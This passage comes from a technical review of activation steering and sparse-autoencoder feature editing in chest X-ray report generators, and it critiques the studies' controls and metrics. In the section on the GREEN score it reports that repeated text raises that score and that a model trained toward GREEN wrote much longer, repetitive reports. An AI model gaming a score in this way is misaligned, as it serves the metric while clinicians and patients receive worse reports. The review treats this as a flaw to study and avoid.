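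Most of the radiology evidence comes from steering. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues instead ablated single features and regenerated the reports, but they did this to find features that affect report errors, not to test whether the features' names were correct.

### How much to add

A small addition may change nothing, while a large one overwhelms the rest of the activation. Bouzid and colleagues tried strengths from 1 to 100 on MAIRA-2 and chose 10 and −10, which changed the text noticeably while keeping it close to normal.

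The average activation at MAIRA-2's layer 15 has a length of 22.34. The table shows how each strength changes an activation of that length, assuming the added direction has length one and is perpendicular to the activation.

| Strength | Length added, relative to the activation | Cosine similarity of new and old activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 45% | 0.91 |
| 25 | 112% | 0.67 |
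| 50 | 224% | 0.41 |
| 100 | 448% | 0.22 |

At a strength of 100, the added direction makes up most of the activation. It is the same at every position, so it obscures the information each position holds about the film and the text so far. The model also bases each new word on the words it has already written, so one odd phrase can lead to others. Even at a strength of −10, one MAIRA-2 report lost its sentence about a pacemaker and gained the meaningless phrase "Left shoulder in situ".

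Damage can also appear where researchers didn't check. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four text-only language models, choosing strengths that kept losses small on three general tests. The models still became worse at predicting ordinary text, and this damage grew with the size of the addition (rank correlation 0.82). Some steered answers were still unfinished when they reached the 4,096-token limit.

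Researchers have to try several steering strengths because no simple formula gives the right one. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviors and found that the distance between the positive and negative examples' activations had almost no relationship to how well steering worked. Studies are easier to compare when they express strength relative to the average activation, as *From Stories to Features* (2026) does with additions of 10%, 25% and 50%.

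### Steering MAIRA-2

Bouzid and colleagues steered 67 features, one at a time, on all 7,906 validation studies. They took the features from the list in their appendix, which they had compiled as a best case for steering. They added each feature's direction at every token in the prompt and the report.

GPT-4o then compared each new report with the original. Using the feature's description, it gave one score from 0 to 1 for change in the described concept (on-target change) and another for change in everything else (off-target change). The researchers counted any score above 0.1 as a change.

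The results were mostly disappointing:

- The best feature for purely on-target change was 10709, which describes clear lungs. It changed only the intended content in 11.3% of reports, or about 890.
- The effusion feature, 6412, produced both kinds of change in 27.4% of reports.
- For the features describing rib fractures, scoliosis and telephone notification, more than half of the reports changed off target, with almost no on-target change.
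- Across all features, about 35% of reports did not change.

Off-target change was more common than on-target change overall.

#### Adding an effusion

In the published example for the effusion feature, the original report described a patchy opacity at the base of the left lung, possibly a developing infection, and no effusion. With α = 10, MAIRA-2 reported a small left pleural effusion. It also described the opacity as streaky and possibly due to atelectasis, but still did not exclude infection. GPT-4o scored the change 1.0 on target and 0.2 off target.

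The effusion direction clearly affected what MAIRA-2 wrote in this case. The change to the opacity is harder to interpret. Bouzid and colleagues attribute it to the fact that effusions and atelectasis often occur together. The feature itself might represent both findings, or MAIRA-2 might have written "atelectasis" because it had just written "effusion". To separate these explanations, researchers could simply insert the effusion sentence into the original report and let the unsteered model continue. If atelectasis still appeared, the text alone would be enough to explain it.

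#### Trying to add a telephone call

Steering did not have the intended effect in the example for feature 10643, described as immediate notification by telephone. The original report described a small right effusion, a catheter in the right pleural space and no pneumothorax. The steered report added a small pneumothorax at the top of the right lung, a left effusion and "tips in the esophagus", but no telephone call. It scored 0.1 on target, too low to count as a change, and 0.7 off target.

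This might mean that the direction merely disrupts the report, or that the feature's description is wrong. Radiologists tend to phone colleagues about urgent findings, such as a new pneumothorax, so the feature could represent urgency instead of the call. One example isn't enough to tell, but researchers could check whether urgent findings become more common across all the steered reports. GPT-4o scored on-target change against the feature's description, so if the description was wrong, it would score a consistent effect as off target.

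#### Reading the scores

A change that scores well can still be dangerous, because the scores measure control over the text and not whether the text is true. In one example for the clear-lungs feature, the original report described a new opacity that raised concern for pneumonia. Steering replaced this with a statement that the lungs were clear, and GPT-4o scored the change 1.0 on target and 0.0 off target. If the opacity was real, the edit removed the most important finding.

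Some off-target changes are serious errors. In one report, steering toward a pacemaker added the device but also changed the reported position of a feeding tube's tip from the stomach to the right atrium of the heart. However, a high off-target score does not always indicate an error. If the original report notes only that there was no significant change and the steered report describes the chest in detail, the score is high even if the two reports agree.

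Using all 7,906 studies also makes on-target change look rarer than it should. For example, adding an effusion to a report that already describes effusions on both sides should change nothing. Bouzid and colleagues acknowledge this and note that it matters more for negative steering, because most concepts are absent from most reports and so can't be removed.

Adding the direction at every token probably also contributes to the side effects. The effusion feature was active on about 1.2% of the sampled positions, but steering added its direction to every token, including, for each image, more than 1,300 tokens of a kind absent from the SAE's training data. Bouzid and colleagues suggest choosing more carefully which tokens to change and by how much.

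This may also explain why features that were active more often tended to steer better (rank correlation 0.40 across 50 features). Bouzid and colleagues suggest that MAIRA-2 learned the frequent features better. But adding a feature everywhere is also closer to normal if the feature is usually active in many places. Steering each feature only where it is normally active would help distinguish the two explanations.

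### Does the 0.90 correlation show linearity?

Features with higher on-target scores at +10 also tended to have higher ones at −10, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Bouzid and colleagues infer that the features stay approximately linear far below the strengths at which they usually activate, so subtracting a direction has roughly the opposite effect of adding it.

The correlation is weak evidence that the effect is symmetrical, because it compares features only by rank. If every feature changed a tenth as many reports at −10 as at +10, the rank correlation would still be 1.

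It may not even show that the two effects are opposite. The table gives invented results for three features, each steered on the same 100 reports.

| Feature | Reports with an effusion at −10 | Unsteered | At +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite effects | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Both signs add effusions | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Both signs remove effusions | 10 | 30 | 10 |

Every edit changes the count by 20. A judge that scored only the size of the change, ignoring its direction, would give all three features the same score. It would also produce a high correlation whenever some features had larger effects than others.

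GPT-4o received some information about the direction of steering. For positive steering, the prompt asked how far the new report had changed to better represent the concept. For negative steering, the researchers inserted "SUPPRESS" into the same sentence, which as printed reads "changed to SUPPRESS better represent the concept". They also supplied separate worked examples for each direction. In the published cases that scored 1.0, the report changed in the intended direction. So GPT-4o probably took some account of direction, but the garbled instruction makes it hard to be sure that it always did.

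The correlation could have appeared even with a perfect judge. Off-target scores at +10 and −10 were also correlated, at 0.71, which suggests that some directions disturb reports more than others, whether the change is positive or negative. Some of that disturbance will affect the named concept by chance, especially if the concept is broad, such as the position of medical devices.

One direct check is to run a labeler such as CheXbert on the reports before and after steering, and count how many gain the finding and how many lose it. Another is to swap the original and steered reports in GPT-4o's prompt. If GPT-4o's score reflects the direction of the change, a successful edit should score close to zero after the swap. Testing linearity would require steering at several strengths between −10 and 10 to see whether the effect grows steadily.

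Steering in opposite directions has also shifted results the same way elsewhere. When Raj steered free-form answers toward or away from hallucination, the average hallucination score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 in both cases.

### Steering Harrison.Rad 1.5

Mall and colleagues steered Harrison.Rad 1.5 with the mean-difference directions from their probing study. They used cases without the finding and added:

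strength × average activation length × direction

at every token, with strengths of −1, 1 and 2. They then measured the change in one logit, which is the raw score a model gives a token before it converts all the scores to probabilities. The token was the first piece of the finding's name.

A finding is "bidirectional" if the logit falls at −1 and rises at both 1 and 2. Eight of 17 chest findings and 11 of 24 musculoskeletal findings qualified. The rest are "subtractive", meaning the direction can suppress the finding but can't reliably introduce it. The table gives the average logit change for some chest findings, rounded to one decimal place.

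| Finding | Strength −1 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | −2.2 | +5.9 | +7.6 | Bidirectional |
| Pulmonary edema | −2.7 | +3.1 | +3.5 | Bidirectional |
| Cardiomegaly | −4.3 | +1.4 | +1.4 | Bidirectional |
| Pleural thickening | −2.4 | +1.6 | +1.1 | Bidirectional |
| Pneumonia | −3.8 | +1.1 | −0.6 | Subtractive |
| Pneumothorax | −3.7 | −0.6 | −2.6 | Subtractive |
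| Pleural effusion | −2.0 | −3.2 | −5.0 | Subtractive |
| Atelectasis | −4.4 | −7.4 | −7.6 | Subtractive |

For eight chest findings, including the last three in the table, the logit fell at every strength, whether the researchers added or subtracted the direction, so "subtractive" overstates the result. For atelectasis, the logit fell further when they added the direction than when they subtracted it. The simplest explanation is that any change of this size lowers the token's logit. The cases also had no finding to suppress, so a lower logit at −1 is poor evidence that the direction could remove one.

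The edits were very strong. A strength of 1 adds a vector as long as the average activation, roughly twice the relative size of MAIRA-2's edit. Doubling the strength often made little difference. For soft tissue swelling, the logit rose by 11.41 at a strength of 1 and 11.42 at 2, which suggests the effect had already reached its limit. Strengths of 0.1 to 0.5 might give clearer results, including for effusion and atelectasis.

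The measurement creates two more problems. First, probabilities depend on the differences between logits. If every token's logit falls by 2, the probabilities stay the same, so a drop in one token's logit doesn't necessarily make that token less likely. Second, the names of different findings can start with the same token. "Pleural effusion" and "pleural thickening" share their first word, so the two tests presumably measured the same token. A higher logit for that token could lead to either finding, or to a statement that the pleura is normal.

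The eight bidirectional chest findings are better evidence that the model responds to these directions, since their logits moved the expected way at all three strengths. But Mall and colleagues measured the model's tendency toward a word and didn't examine complete reports. A higher logit for "pacemaker" could precede a statement that there is no pacemaker. They advise checking the subtractive findings against generated text before relying on them to introduce a finding. The same check would be useful for the bidirectional findings.

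The results also show that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how well steering works. Among chest findings, the bidirectional ones had a higher average AUROC than the others (0.93 against 0.82), but among musculoskeletal findings they had a lower one (0.87 against 0.92). The direction for a loose body in a joint separated held-out cases almost perfectly, but adding it lowered the logit by 3.75.

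### Redrawing the X-ray with SAE-Rad

Abdulaal and colleagues changed features in an image encoder and examined pictures instead of reports. They trained a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise, to redraw chest X-rays from Rad-DINO's class token. Their test worked as follows:

1. Encode a film and pass its class token through the SAE.
2. Set one feature's strength to 15 to add it, or to 0 to remove it.
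3. Turn the edited strengths back into a class token, with a correction for the SAE's reconstruction error.
4. Have the diffusion model draw an X-ray from the new token.

In the published examples, changing the pacemaker feature or the enlarged-heart feature made the device or the enlargement appear or disappear in the image as expected. Subtracting one image from the other highlighted the area that had changed.

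The pictures support the names of these two features. If a name had been wrong because it came from other parts of the radiologists' reports, the edit would probably have changed the image differently. But the researchers selected both features by hand and did not report how often the edits worked or how much else they changed. The diffusion model was also trained on images of real patients, many of whom have both a pacemaker and an enlarged heart, so it might change the heart when the edit is meant to add only a pacemaker. Measuring heart size before and after the edit would test for this.

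The researchers didn't generate a report from the edited token, so the experiment can't show whether a report would change. A new SAE-Rad report would reveal little anyway, because SAE-Rad is designed to add the pacemaker feature's description to the writing model's input when that feature is switched on.

The redrawn films could still help test a report generator. Researchers could give it matched films with and without a pacemaker, then check both the report and the feature being tested. The films would need more detail, though, because the diffusion model worked with 128 by 128 pixels, while MAIRA-2 takes films of 518 by 518. Fine structures such as pacemaker wires may be lost at the lower resolution.

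### Controls for a convincing test

The first control is a set of random directions of the same length, because any large enough edit can change a report. Neither the MAIRA-2 study nor the Harrison.Rad 1.5 report includes this control. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two of the higher steering strengths. The direction under test had a much larger effect, but comparing it only with the unsteered model would have misstated the size of that effect. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), random directions made almost no difference. Because the results vary, researchers have to measure the effect of random directions for each model.

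A random direction can disturb a model less than a learned direction of the same length, which makes it a weak control. *SteerCheck* (2026) matches directions by how much they change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts. Raj used random directions matched each way, by length and by effect on predictions, as well as directions rebuilt after randomly swapping the positive and negative examples. The learned directions shifted behavior by 0.124 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the shifts from all three controls stayed near zero. For a report generator, researchers could increase the strength of the random directions until they cause as much off-target change as the feature does, and then compare the on-target changes.

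To test whether a direction can introduce a finding, researchers should use studies where the unsteered report doesn't mention that finding. If 40% of reports already describe an effusion, even a perfect effusion feature could add one to only the other 60%. To test removal, researchers should use studies where the unsteered report does mention the finding. Image labels are useful in both tests for checking whether steering corrected the report, as it would by adding an effusion that the model had missed.

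Researchers should also count the reports that change in the wrong direction. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that steering worked on average with every type of prompt tested but often had the opposite effect on individual examples.

The last comparison is with prompting the model, for example by mentioning a suspected effusion in the Indication section of MAIRA-2's prompt. Bouzid and colleagues cite a benchmark by Wu and colleagues in which almost all steering methods did far worse than prompting. Prompting shows how readily the model will write about a finding and whether steering is worth using to control reports, but it can't show what a feature represents.

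The table shows how the results might look for 1,000 studies with no effusion in the unsteered report. The numbers are invented.

| Change to the model or prompt | Reports that gain an effusion | Reports with other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion direction | 300 | 550 |
| Random directions, same length | 20 | 250 |
| Random directions, matched for other changes | 60 | 550 |
| Suspected effusion mentioned in the prompt | 450 | 200 |

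The effusion direction adds 240 more effusions to the reports than random directions that disturb the reports equally. This would be good evidence that MAIRA-2 can use the direction to write about effusions. The prompt adds even more effusions and changes the rest of the report less, so it would be the better tool for adding effusions to reports. On films that show no fluid, all the added effusions would be false.

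## Finding and editing the features behind report errors

Bouzid and colleagues steered MAIRA-2 with mixed success. They started from a feature's name and looked for that concept in the new report. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues instead started from errors, searching RadVLM, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne for features whose removal changes the number of errors in a report. They then weakened or strengthened those features while the model wrote. This method doesn't require naming any feature, but it depends heavily on how one counts errors.

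### How GREEN counts errors

Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, had GPT-4 compare 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports, then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to reproduce its judgments. The model compares a generated report with the radiologist's, counts the findings that match, and counts clinically significant errors of six types:

- **False finding:** the generated report has a finding that the radiologist's lacks.
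- **Missing finding:** the generated report omits one that the radiologist's has.
- **Wrong location**
- **Wrong severity**
- **False comparison:** the generated report mentions a comparison with an earlier exam that the radiologist's lacks.
- **Missing comparison:** the generated report omits a change since an earlier exam.

The GREEN score combines the counts:

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

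A report with no matched findings scores 0.

On 200 report pairs whose errors six radiologists had counted, GREEN's agreement with the radiologists was 0.63 on Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, compared with 0.48 to 0.64 among the radiologists themselves. But the candidate reports in those pairs came from a collection of existing reports. On 624 reports written by three report generators, Corbière and colleagues measured an agreement of only 0.19, compared with 0.24 for the number of words in each report. They also found that repeating a report's text raised its GREEN score by 0.08 on average. In an earlier project, a model trained to score higher on GREEN wrote reports up to 2.5 times longer, mostly through repetition.

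### Screening features one at a time

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used the same procedure for each of the three models. For RadVLM, it ran at layers 8, 16, 20 and 24:

1. Rank validation studies by the number of GREEN errors in the model's reports. Keep the 500 or so features per layer whose average activation differs most between the quarter with the most errors and the quarter with the fewest.
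2. Ablate one of these features, have the model rewrite its reports on 100 validation studies, and count the errors again.
3. For each error type, calculate the average change per report:

   Δ = average of (errors after ablation − errors before)

4. If Δ is negative, removing the feature reduced that error, so put it on the "suppress" list. If Δ is positive, put it on the "boost" list.

The first step probably favors features that track very sick patients or long reports, since both give a model more chances to make mistakes. The ablation is supposed to identify which features contribute to the errors. For example, removing feature 1925 at layer 16 raised missing findings by 0.37 per report across the 100 studies, so the feature went on the boost list.

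The screen covers only false findings, missing findings, wrong locations and wrong severities, because the researchers had filtered out references to earlier exams. If a feature is on the suppress list for one error type and the boost list for another, the procedure suppresses it.

### The edit

At each token, the edit sets the strengths of the suppressed features to zero, doubles those of the boosted features and leaves the rest alone. It then adds part of the resulting difference to the residual stream:

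δ = decode(edited strengths) − decode(original strengths)

new activation = old activation + α × δ

Here "decode" is the SAE's decoder, so δ is what the boosted features were contributing, minus what the suppressed features were contributing.

The edit weakens suppressed features only by a fraction α, although the paper describes them as zeroed. Using 200 validation studies, the researchers set α to 0.2 for RadVLM and 0.5 for the other two models. A suppressed feature in RadVLM therefore keeps 80% of its contribution, and a boosted one gains 20%. The final edit changes many features at once, although the screen tested them separately.

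The whole procedure took about 27 GPU-hours for RadVLM, compared with about 350 for improving the model through reinforcement learning.

### The gains

The MIMIC-CXR test set had 3,314 studies. The researchers also tested RadVLM on 3,307 studies from IU-Xray, a public collection from Indiana University, without changing the SAEs, the feature lists or α. The table gives GREEN as a percentage, along with F1 on the CheXpert categories labelled by CheXbert.

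| Model and test set | GREEN, unsteered | GREEN, steered | CheXbert F1, unsteered | CheXbert F1, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadVLM, MIMIC-CXR | 27.7 | 28.8 | 47.7 | 50.3 |
| LLaVA-Rad, MIMIC-CXR | 28.5 | 31.4 | 53.3 | 52.6 |
| CheXOne, MIMIC-CXR | 22.3 | 24.9 | 35.5 | 38.7 |
| RadVLM, IU-Xray | 49.7 | 53.6 | 49.2 | 47.0 |

GREEN scores rose in every case, and on MIMIC-CXR all three gains had p < 0.001. CheXbert F1 rose in two cases and fell in two, so whether the reports improved depends partly on the score used.

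The largest gain reported in the paper's abstract is 17%, for CheXOne on a composite of four scores. This figure appears to come from an arithmetic error. The paper's table lists the unsteered model's composite score as 25.0, but the paper's formula gives 26.6, which would reduce the gain to about 10%.

### How GREEN rises while errors increase

For RadVLM, the researchers also broke down the errors by type. On MIMIC-CXR, the steered model made more significant errors than the unsteered one.

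| Error type | Unsteered, MIMIC-CXR | Steered, MIMIC-CXR | Change, MIMIC-CXR | Change, IU-Xray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False finding | 5,305 | 6,417 | +1,112 | +223 |
| Missing finding | 7,888 | 7,234 | −654 | −850 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 | 1,208 | +168 | +76 |
| Wrong severity | 881 | 953 | +72 | −65 |
| False comparison | 194 | 136 | −58 | −78 |
| Missing comparison | 71 | 66 | −5 | −19 |
| Total | 15,379 | 16,014 | +635 | −713 |

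GREEN can still rise because it treats the two main kinds of error differently. Recovering a missing finding adds a match and removes an error, while a false finding only adds an error. Suppose a report has 4 matched findings and 4 errors, one of which is a missing finding. Its score is 4/8, or 0.50. If steering recovers the missing finding, the report has 5 matches and 3 errors, and its score is 5/8, or 0.63. If steering also adds a false finding, the report has 4 errors again, but its score is 5/9, or 0.56, which is higher than before steering.

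A second false finding would bring the score back to 5/10, or 0.50. In general, one recovered finding makes up for this many false ones:

false findings offset = 1 / GREEN

At RadVLM's average score of 0.277, that is about 3.6. The steered model added about two errors of other kinds for each missing finding it eliminated, well within that limit. The comparison is approximate because the average of many scores isn't the score of an average report, and because some of the 654 missing findings may have turned into location or severity errors. Still, the worse a model's reports are, the more invented findings it can add for each one it recovers without lowering its GREEN score.

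Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the findings. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues argue that the extra false findings mostly reflect more complete reports with some repeated stock phrases, rather than dangerous inventions. They base this on the text where a few features activate in unsteered reports. They didn't sort the extra false findings by kind or severity, and they don't give the length of the steered reports, which would help show how much of the change is repetition.

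In some of the IU-Xray examples, steering added important false findings. It added a compression deformity of a vertebra to the report for a patient with a slightly large heart. It also added a pleural effusion and atelectasis to a correct report of a normal study, and the score fell from 1.00 to 0.20.

A report's score can also rise while the most important finding is still missing. For a patient with a dense nodule in the right lower lung, both the unsteered and the steered reports said the lungs were clear. The steered report described the heart size better and listed more findings as absent, and the score rose from 0 to 0.75.

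### Did the screen find the right features?

The edit combined features that had each seemed to reduce a type of error. If those effects were real and roughly added up, all four types should have become less common. On MIMIC-CXR, missing findings fell by 8%, but false findings rose by 21%, wrong locations by 16% and wrong severities by 8%.

Part of the explanation is the rule of suppressing any feature that is on both the suppress and boost lists. Removing feature 30874 at layer 20 reduced missing findings by 0.14 per report but increased false findings by 0.33, so the feature was on the suppress list for missing findings and the boost list for false ones. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues adopted the rule to minimize hallucinations, but by their measurements, suppressing this feature makes hallucinations more common.

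#### A shift shared by every feature

At layer 24, removing a feature increased false findings for 494 of the 500 features tested. The paper presents this as a fact about how the layer is organized. It would be surprising if nearly every shortlisted feature prevented false findings, and a simpler explanation is possible.

Every Δ uses the same unedited reports as its baseline. Suppose those reports contain 150 false findings, and removing any feature gives about 160, with a standard deviation of 4. Then about 497 of 500 features would appear to prevent false findings, even though no feature has a specific effect. This could happen because the unedited reports contained unusually few false findings by chance, or because any disturbance at that layer makes the reports slightly worse.

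Other layers provide some evidence about which explanation is right. At layer 16, removing a feature reduced wrong-severity errors for 450 features and increased them for 14, while at layer 8 the counts were 234 and 184. If both layers were compared against the same unedited reports, an unusual baseline would have shifted both results equally. A general effect of disturbing the layer could differ between layers, so it fits these results better.

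Removing random features at the same layer would measure the shift, and subtracting their average Δ would correct for it. The ranking of features would stay the same, but many would switch between the boost and suppress lists, so the edit would have the opposite effect on them.

#### Small samples

Some of the effects found in the screen could also be due to chance, because it tests about 500 features per layer, using 100 reports for each feature. If an irrelevant edit changed the number of false findings in a report by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, the average over 100 reports would have a standard error of 0.1. The largest of 500 such averages would be about 0.3 by chance, and the largest increase in false findings at layer 16 was 0.30. The paper gives no standard errors, so it's hard to tell how many of the selected features would be selected again on another 100 studies.

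That largest increase belongs to feature 15810, which activates on repetition loops. It was active in only 43 of 9,951 studies, so a random sample of 100 has about a one-in-three chance of including one. Yet removing it supposedly added 0.30 false findings per report, or 30 across the sample. One report stuck in a loop might account for all 30, or the feature might matter at activations too weak to be included in the count of 43. Otherwise, something else caused the extra findings. In all three cases, the 0.30 average doesn't describe what the feature does in a typical report.

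#### The missing control

Neither the paper nor its appendices include a random-feature control. The small p-values suggest that the GREEN gains would probably hold up on another sample of test studies, but they don't test whether the gains came from choosing these particular features. Doubling some other set of common features might also make RadVLM write more complete reports.

A good control would apply the same edit to random features that are active about as often and as strongly as the selected ones. Another would boost the features meant for suppression and suppress those meant for boosting, which should lower the GREEN score if the screen works.

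### Are the "boost" features shared across models?

*Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* claims that the features which improve reports are similar across the three models, while those behind hallucinations differ. A feature's number identifies it only within its own SAE, so Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compared the features' effects instead. For each model, layer and list, they took up to 100 top features and averaged their Δ values for each of the four error types. The cosine similarity of these four averages between models was 0.91 to 0.95 for the boost lists and as low as 0.25 for the suppress lists.

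High similarity between the boost lists is almost built in. The researchers chose those features because removing them increased errors, so the averages will be mostly positive, and any two sets of positive numbers point in broadly the same direction. Take two invented models, with the error types in the order false, missing, location and severity:

- Model A: (0.10, 0.20, 0.05, 0.03)
- Model B: (0.20, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03)

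Model A's features mainly affect missing findings and model B's mainly affect false ones, yet the cosine similarity is 0.81.

The suppress lists are also selected by sign, so sign selection alone doesn't explain why they are less similar. A shared upward shift in Δ would explain it. If removing almost any feature adds errors, the boost averages become larger and more alike. A suppress feature needs a negative Δ for only one error type, and the shift raises its values for the other three. Averaging many such features mixes positive and negative numbers that partly cancel, so the direction of the average depends on small differences.

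The confidence intervals don't help much because they come from resampling four values, one per layer, and ignore the uncertainty from using only 100 studies. On the paper's second similarity measure, the boost and suppress intervals for RadVLM and CheXOne overlap (0.56 to 0.94 for boost, 0.45 to 0.71 for suppress), contrary to the paper's claim that the intervals for the two kinds of list never do.

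This evidence doesn't support the claim that the models share boost features. Even a sound version of the comparison would show only that features in different models affect the same types of error. For example, a feature for devices in one model and a feature for stock negative phrases in another could both reduce missing findings. Repeating the analysis with random features, sorted into lists by the same rule, would show how much similarity the method produces on its own.

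### Steering away invented comparisons

A narrower target makes it easier to tell whether an edit did what it was meant to do. Report generators sometimes say that a finding is "unchanged" or "worse" when they have been given only one film. They learn this from radiologists' reports, since more than 76% of those in MIMIC-CXR's training data refer to earlier exams. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, built a direction for this error without an SAE:

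1. Take two versions of the same report, the original and one with the references to earlier exams removed. Run the model on each, with the film, and subtract the activations at the last token.
2. Have a language model sort the findings by type of change, such as improved, worsened or unchanged, and compute the main direction of difference for each type.
3. Make these directions perpendicular to one another, using a procedure called QR decomposition, and average them.
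4. Subtract the result from the model's activations as it writes, while keeping the length of each activation the same.

The main tests used BiomedGPT, a general medical model, to write only the Impression section for 1,000 cases from each dataset. Li and colleagues scored the results with FilBERT, a classifier trained to detect references to earlier exams. They also measured the share of words in phrases such as "no interval change" and the average F1 over the 14 CheXpert categories. The table gives the published result with the best FilBERT score for each dataset.

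| Test set | FilBERT score (lower is better) | Share of comparison words | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.237 → 0.189 | 0.0081 → 0.0079 | 0.224 → 0.321 |
| CheXpert Plus | 0.223 → 0.153 | 0.158 → 0.172 | 0.303 → 0.323 |
| IU-Xray | 0.198 → 0.124 | 0.166 → 0.120 | 0.412 → 0.416 |

Li and colleagues ran controls that the RadVLM study lacks. They tested random directions, shuffled versions of their direction and directions perpendicular to it. None of these reduced the FilBERT score, so the effect seems to depend on the specific direction they found. They built that direction from MIMIC-CXR reports, and it also worked on the other two datasets, although they used a different steering strength for each dataset and reported the best one.

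The two measures of comparison language don't agree well, however. On MIMIC-CXR, the count of comparison words barely changed, while the count of sentences with invented comparisons fell from 0.22 to 0.16 per report. On CheXpert Plus, the word count rose. The word count may be unreliable, since the paper's examples list it as 0.00 for reports that contain "stable" and "unchanged".

The improvement in F1 is more doubtful. In one row of the results, the steering strength is zero and both measures of comparison language are identical to the baseline, but F1 is 0.07 higher. That row uses a method that inserts the direction as an extra token, so "zero" may mean that the setting doesn't apply. But if the reports were unchanged, most of the 0.097 gain on MIMIC-CXR came from something other than steering.

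The edit makes broader changes in Li and colleagues' examples than their word "surgical" suggests. One unsteered report described pleural effusions, edema, severe cardiomegaly and pacemaker leads, with several comparisons to an earlier film. The steered version was "mild pulmonary edema with bilateral pleural effusions," which left out the cardiomegaly and pacemaker leads as well as the comparisons.

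The third step of the method, QR decomposition, may contribute to this. Li and colleagues say it isolates the habit of making comparisons from clinical content, but it only makes the directions perpendicular to one another. To do so, it removes from each direction the part shared with earlier ones, which is the part Li and colleagues want to keep. Suppose two directions each have a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the habit, and the rest of each is unrelated clinical content. Their plain average has a similarity of 0.95 with the habit, but their average after QR has a similarity of only 0.84.

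The method had no effect on LLaVA-Med. Li and colleagues suggest that steering works better in models like BiomedGPT, whose decoder receives image information at every layer through a separate mechanism. But LLaVA-Med's reports contained no comparison phrases even without steering, so the method had almost nothing to suppress.

### A feature that affects answers to reworded questions

The best-controlled edit of a single SAE feature in a medical model comes from work on question answering. That work edited feature 3818, which Sadanandan and Behzadan linked to MedGemma-4B's changed answers in *PSF-Med*.

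Sadanandan and Behzadan found the feature by comparing activations for the original and reworded versions of a question and looking for large differences. When they varied the wording for the same X-ray, the feature's strength was 302 to 386 for "Is there evidence of…?" and 0 to 50 for "Can you see…?" The word "evidence" wasn't responsible, because the strength was only 68 for "Any evidence of… here?" but 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?", which doesn't contain the word. They conclude that the feature tracks formal language and makes the model less likely to answer "yes".

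That account fits many, but not all, of the changed answers. In one published example, MedGemma answered "no" to "Does this show atelectasis?" and "yes" to "Is there evidence of lung collapse?", the reverse of what the account predicts.

The researchers set the feature to zero for every question in a larger test to see whether it mattered beyond the 158 changed answers they first studied. They also ran a control with feature 11042, which has a similar average activation but no relationship to changed answers.

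| Edit (4,407 MIMIC-CXR questions) | Changed answers | Accuracy | Answers that change with another patient's film |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 78.2% | 30.8% |
| Feature 11042 set to zero | 15.4% | 78.1% | 30.9% |
| Feature 3818 set to zero | 10.8% | 76.9% | 32.4% |
| Questions rewritten in one standard form | 12.4% | 77.6% | 30.2% |
| Feature 3818 set to zero and questions rewritten | 9.2% | 76.1% | 33.1% |

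With feature 3818 removed, swapping the film changed slightly more answers than before (last column). It would have changed fewer if the model had become more consistent by ignoring the film. The edit also worked on PadChest, a Spanish dataset, where changed answers fell from 42.4% to 33.8%. Removing a random feature instead gave 42.2%.

The control group had only one matched feature, and testing a few hundred would show how unusual the result is. Removing five other features that predicted changed answers lowered the rate only to 14.1%, so a feature can be a good predictor without having this effect. Rewriting each question in a standard form achieved about two thirds of the improvement and lost half as much accuracy.

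For report generators, the result is useful mainly as an example of how to run the test. The feature responds to how a user phrases a question, but a report generator usually receives the same instruction every time. Yes-or-no answers are also easy to score without a metric like GREEN.

The layers where such a feature is found may not be the best place to fix the problem. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) trained small sets of weights added to MedGemma-4B to keep its answers consistent when questions were reworded. Changed answers fell from 14.6% to 4.4% on 158 questions, with no significant loss of accuracy. However, training the early layers reduced the differences between reworded questions more than training the middle layers, which they had chosen because of the feature.

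## Writing the report from named features

Ablation and steering test whether a finished report generator uses a feature. Some researchers instead build systems that write the report from named features, so that a reader who doubts a sentence can look up the feature behind it. Names matter more in these systems because a wrong one puts a wrong sentence in a patient's report, whereas a wrong name for a MAIRA-2 feature misleads the people studying the model.

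### How SAE-Rad writes a report

SAE-Rad starts from the sparse autoencoder that Abdulaal and colleagues trained on Rad-DINO's class token. It handles a new film in three steps:

1. Encode the film and list the features whose strength exceeds a threshold.
2. Look up the description that Claude wrote for each feature in advance. Attach an importance score from 0 to 1, based on the feature's strength.
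3. Give the descriptions and scores to Claude, which writes the findings as one paragraph of no more than five or six sentences.

Claude has to be selective because some features don't belong in a report, such as one that responds to piercings and another that responds to films with inverted colors. Claude also receives the indication and up to three of the patient's past reports. Its instructions allow it to discuss implications and make deductions. They also include a warning that some descriptions may be wrong and a direction to resolve conflicts by importance score or majority.

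The system is cheap to train because no part of it has to learn to write radiology reports. Abdulaal and colleagues estimate a training cost of $3.25, compared with $4,000 for MAIRA-2. Their estimate seems to cover only the sparse autoencoder, not training Rad-DINO or having Claude describe the features.

### SAE-Rad's scores

The main score is RadFact, which Bannur and colleagues introduced alongside MAIRA-2. A general language model, Llama 3 70B, takes each sentence of one report and judges whether it follows from the other report:

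precision = generated sentences that the radiologist's report supports / all generated sentences

recall = radiologist's sentences that the generated report supports / all the radiologist's sentences

The 52.9% of MAIRA-2's sentences that the radiologists' reports supported is its RadFact precision. RadFact F1 combines precision and recall in the usual way.

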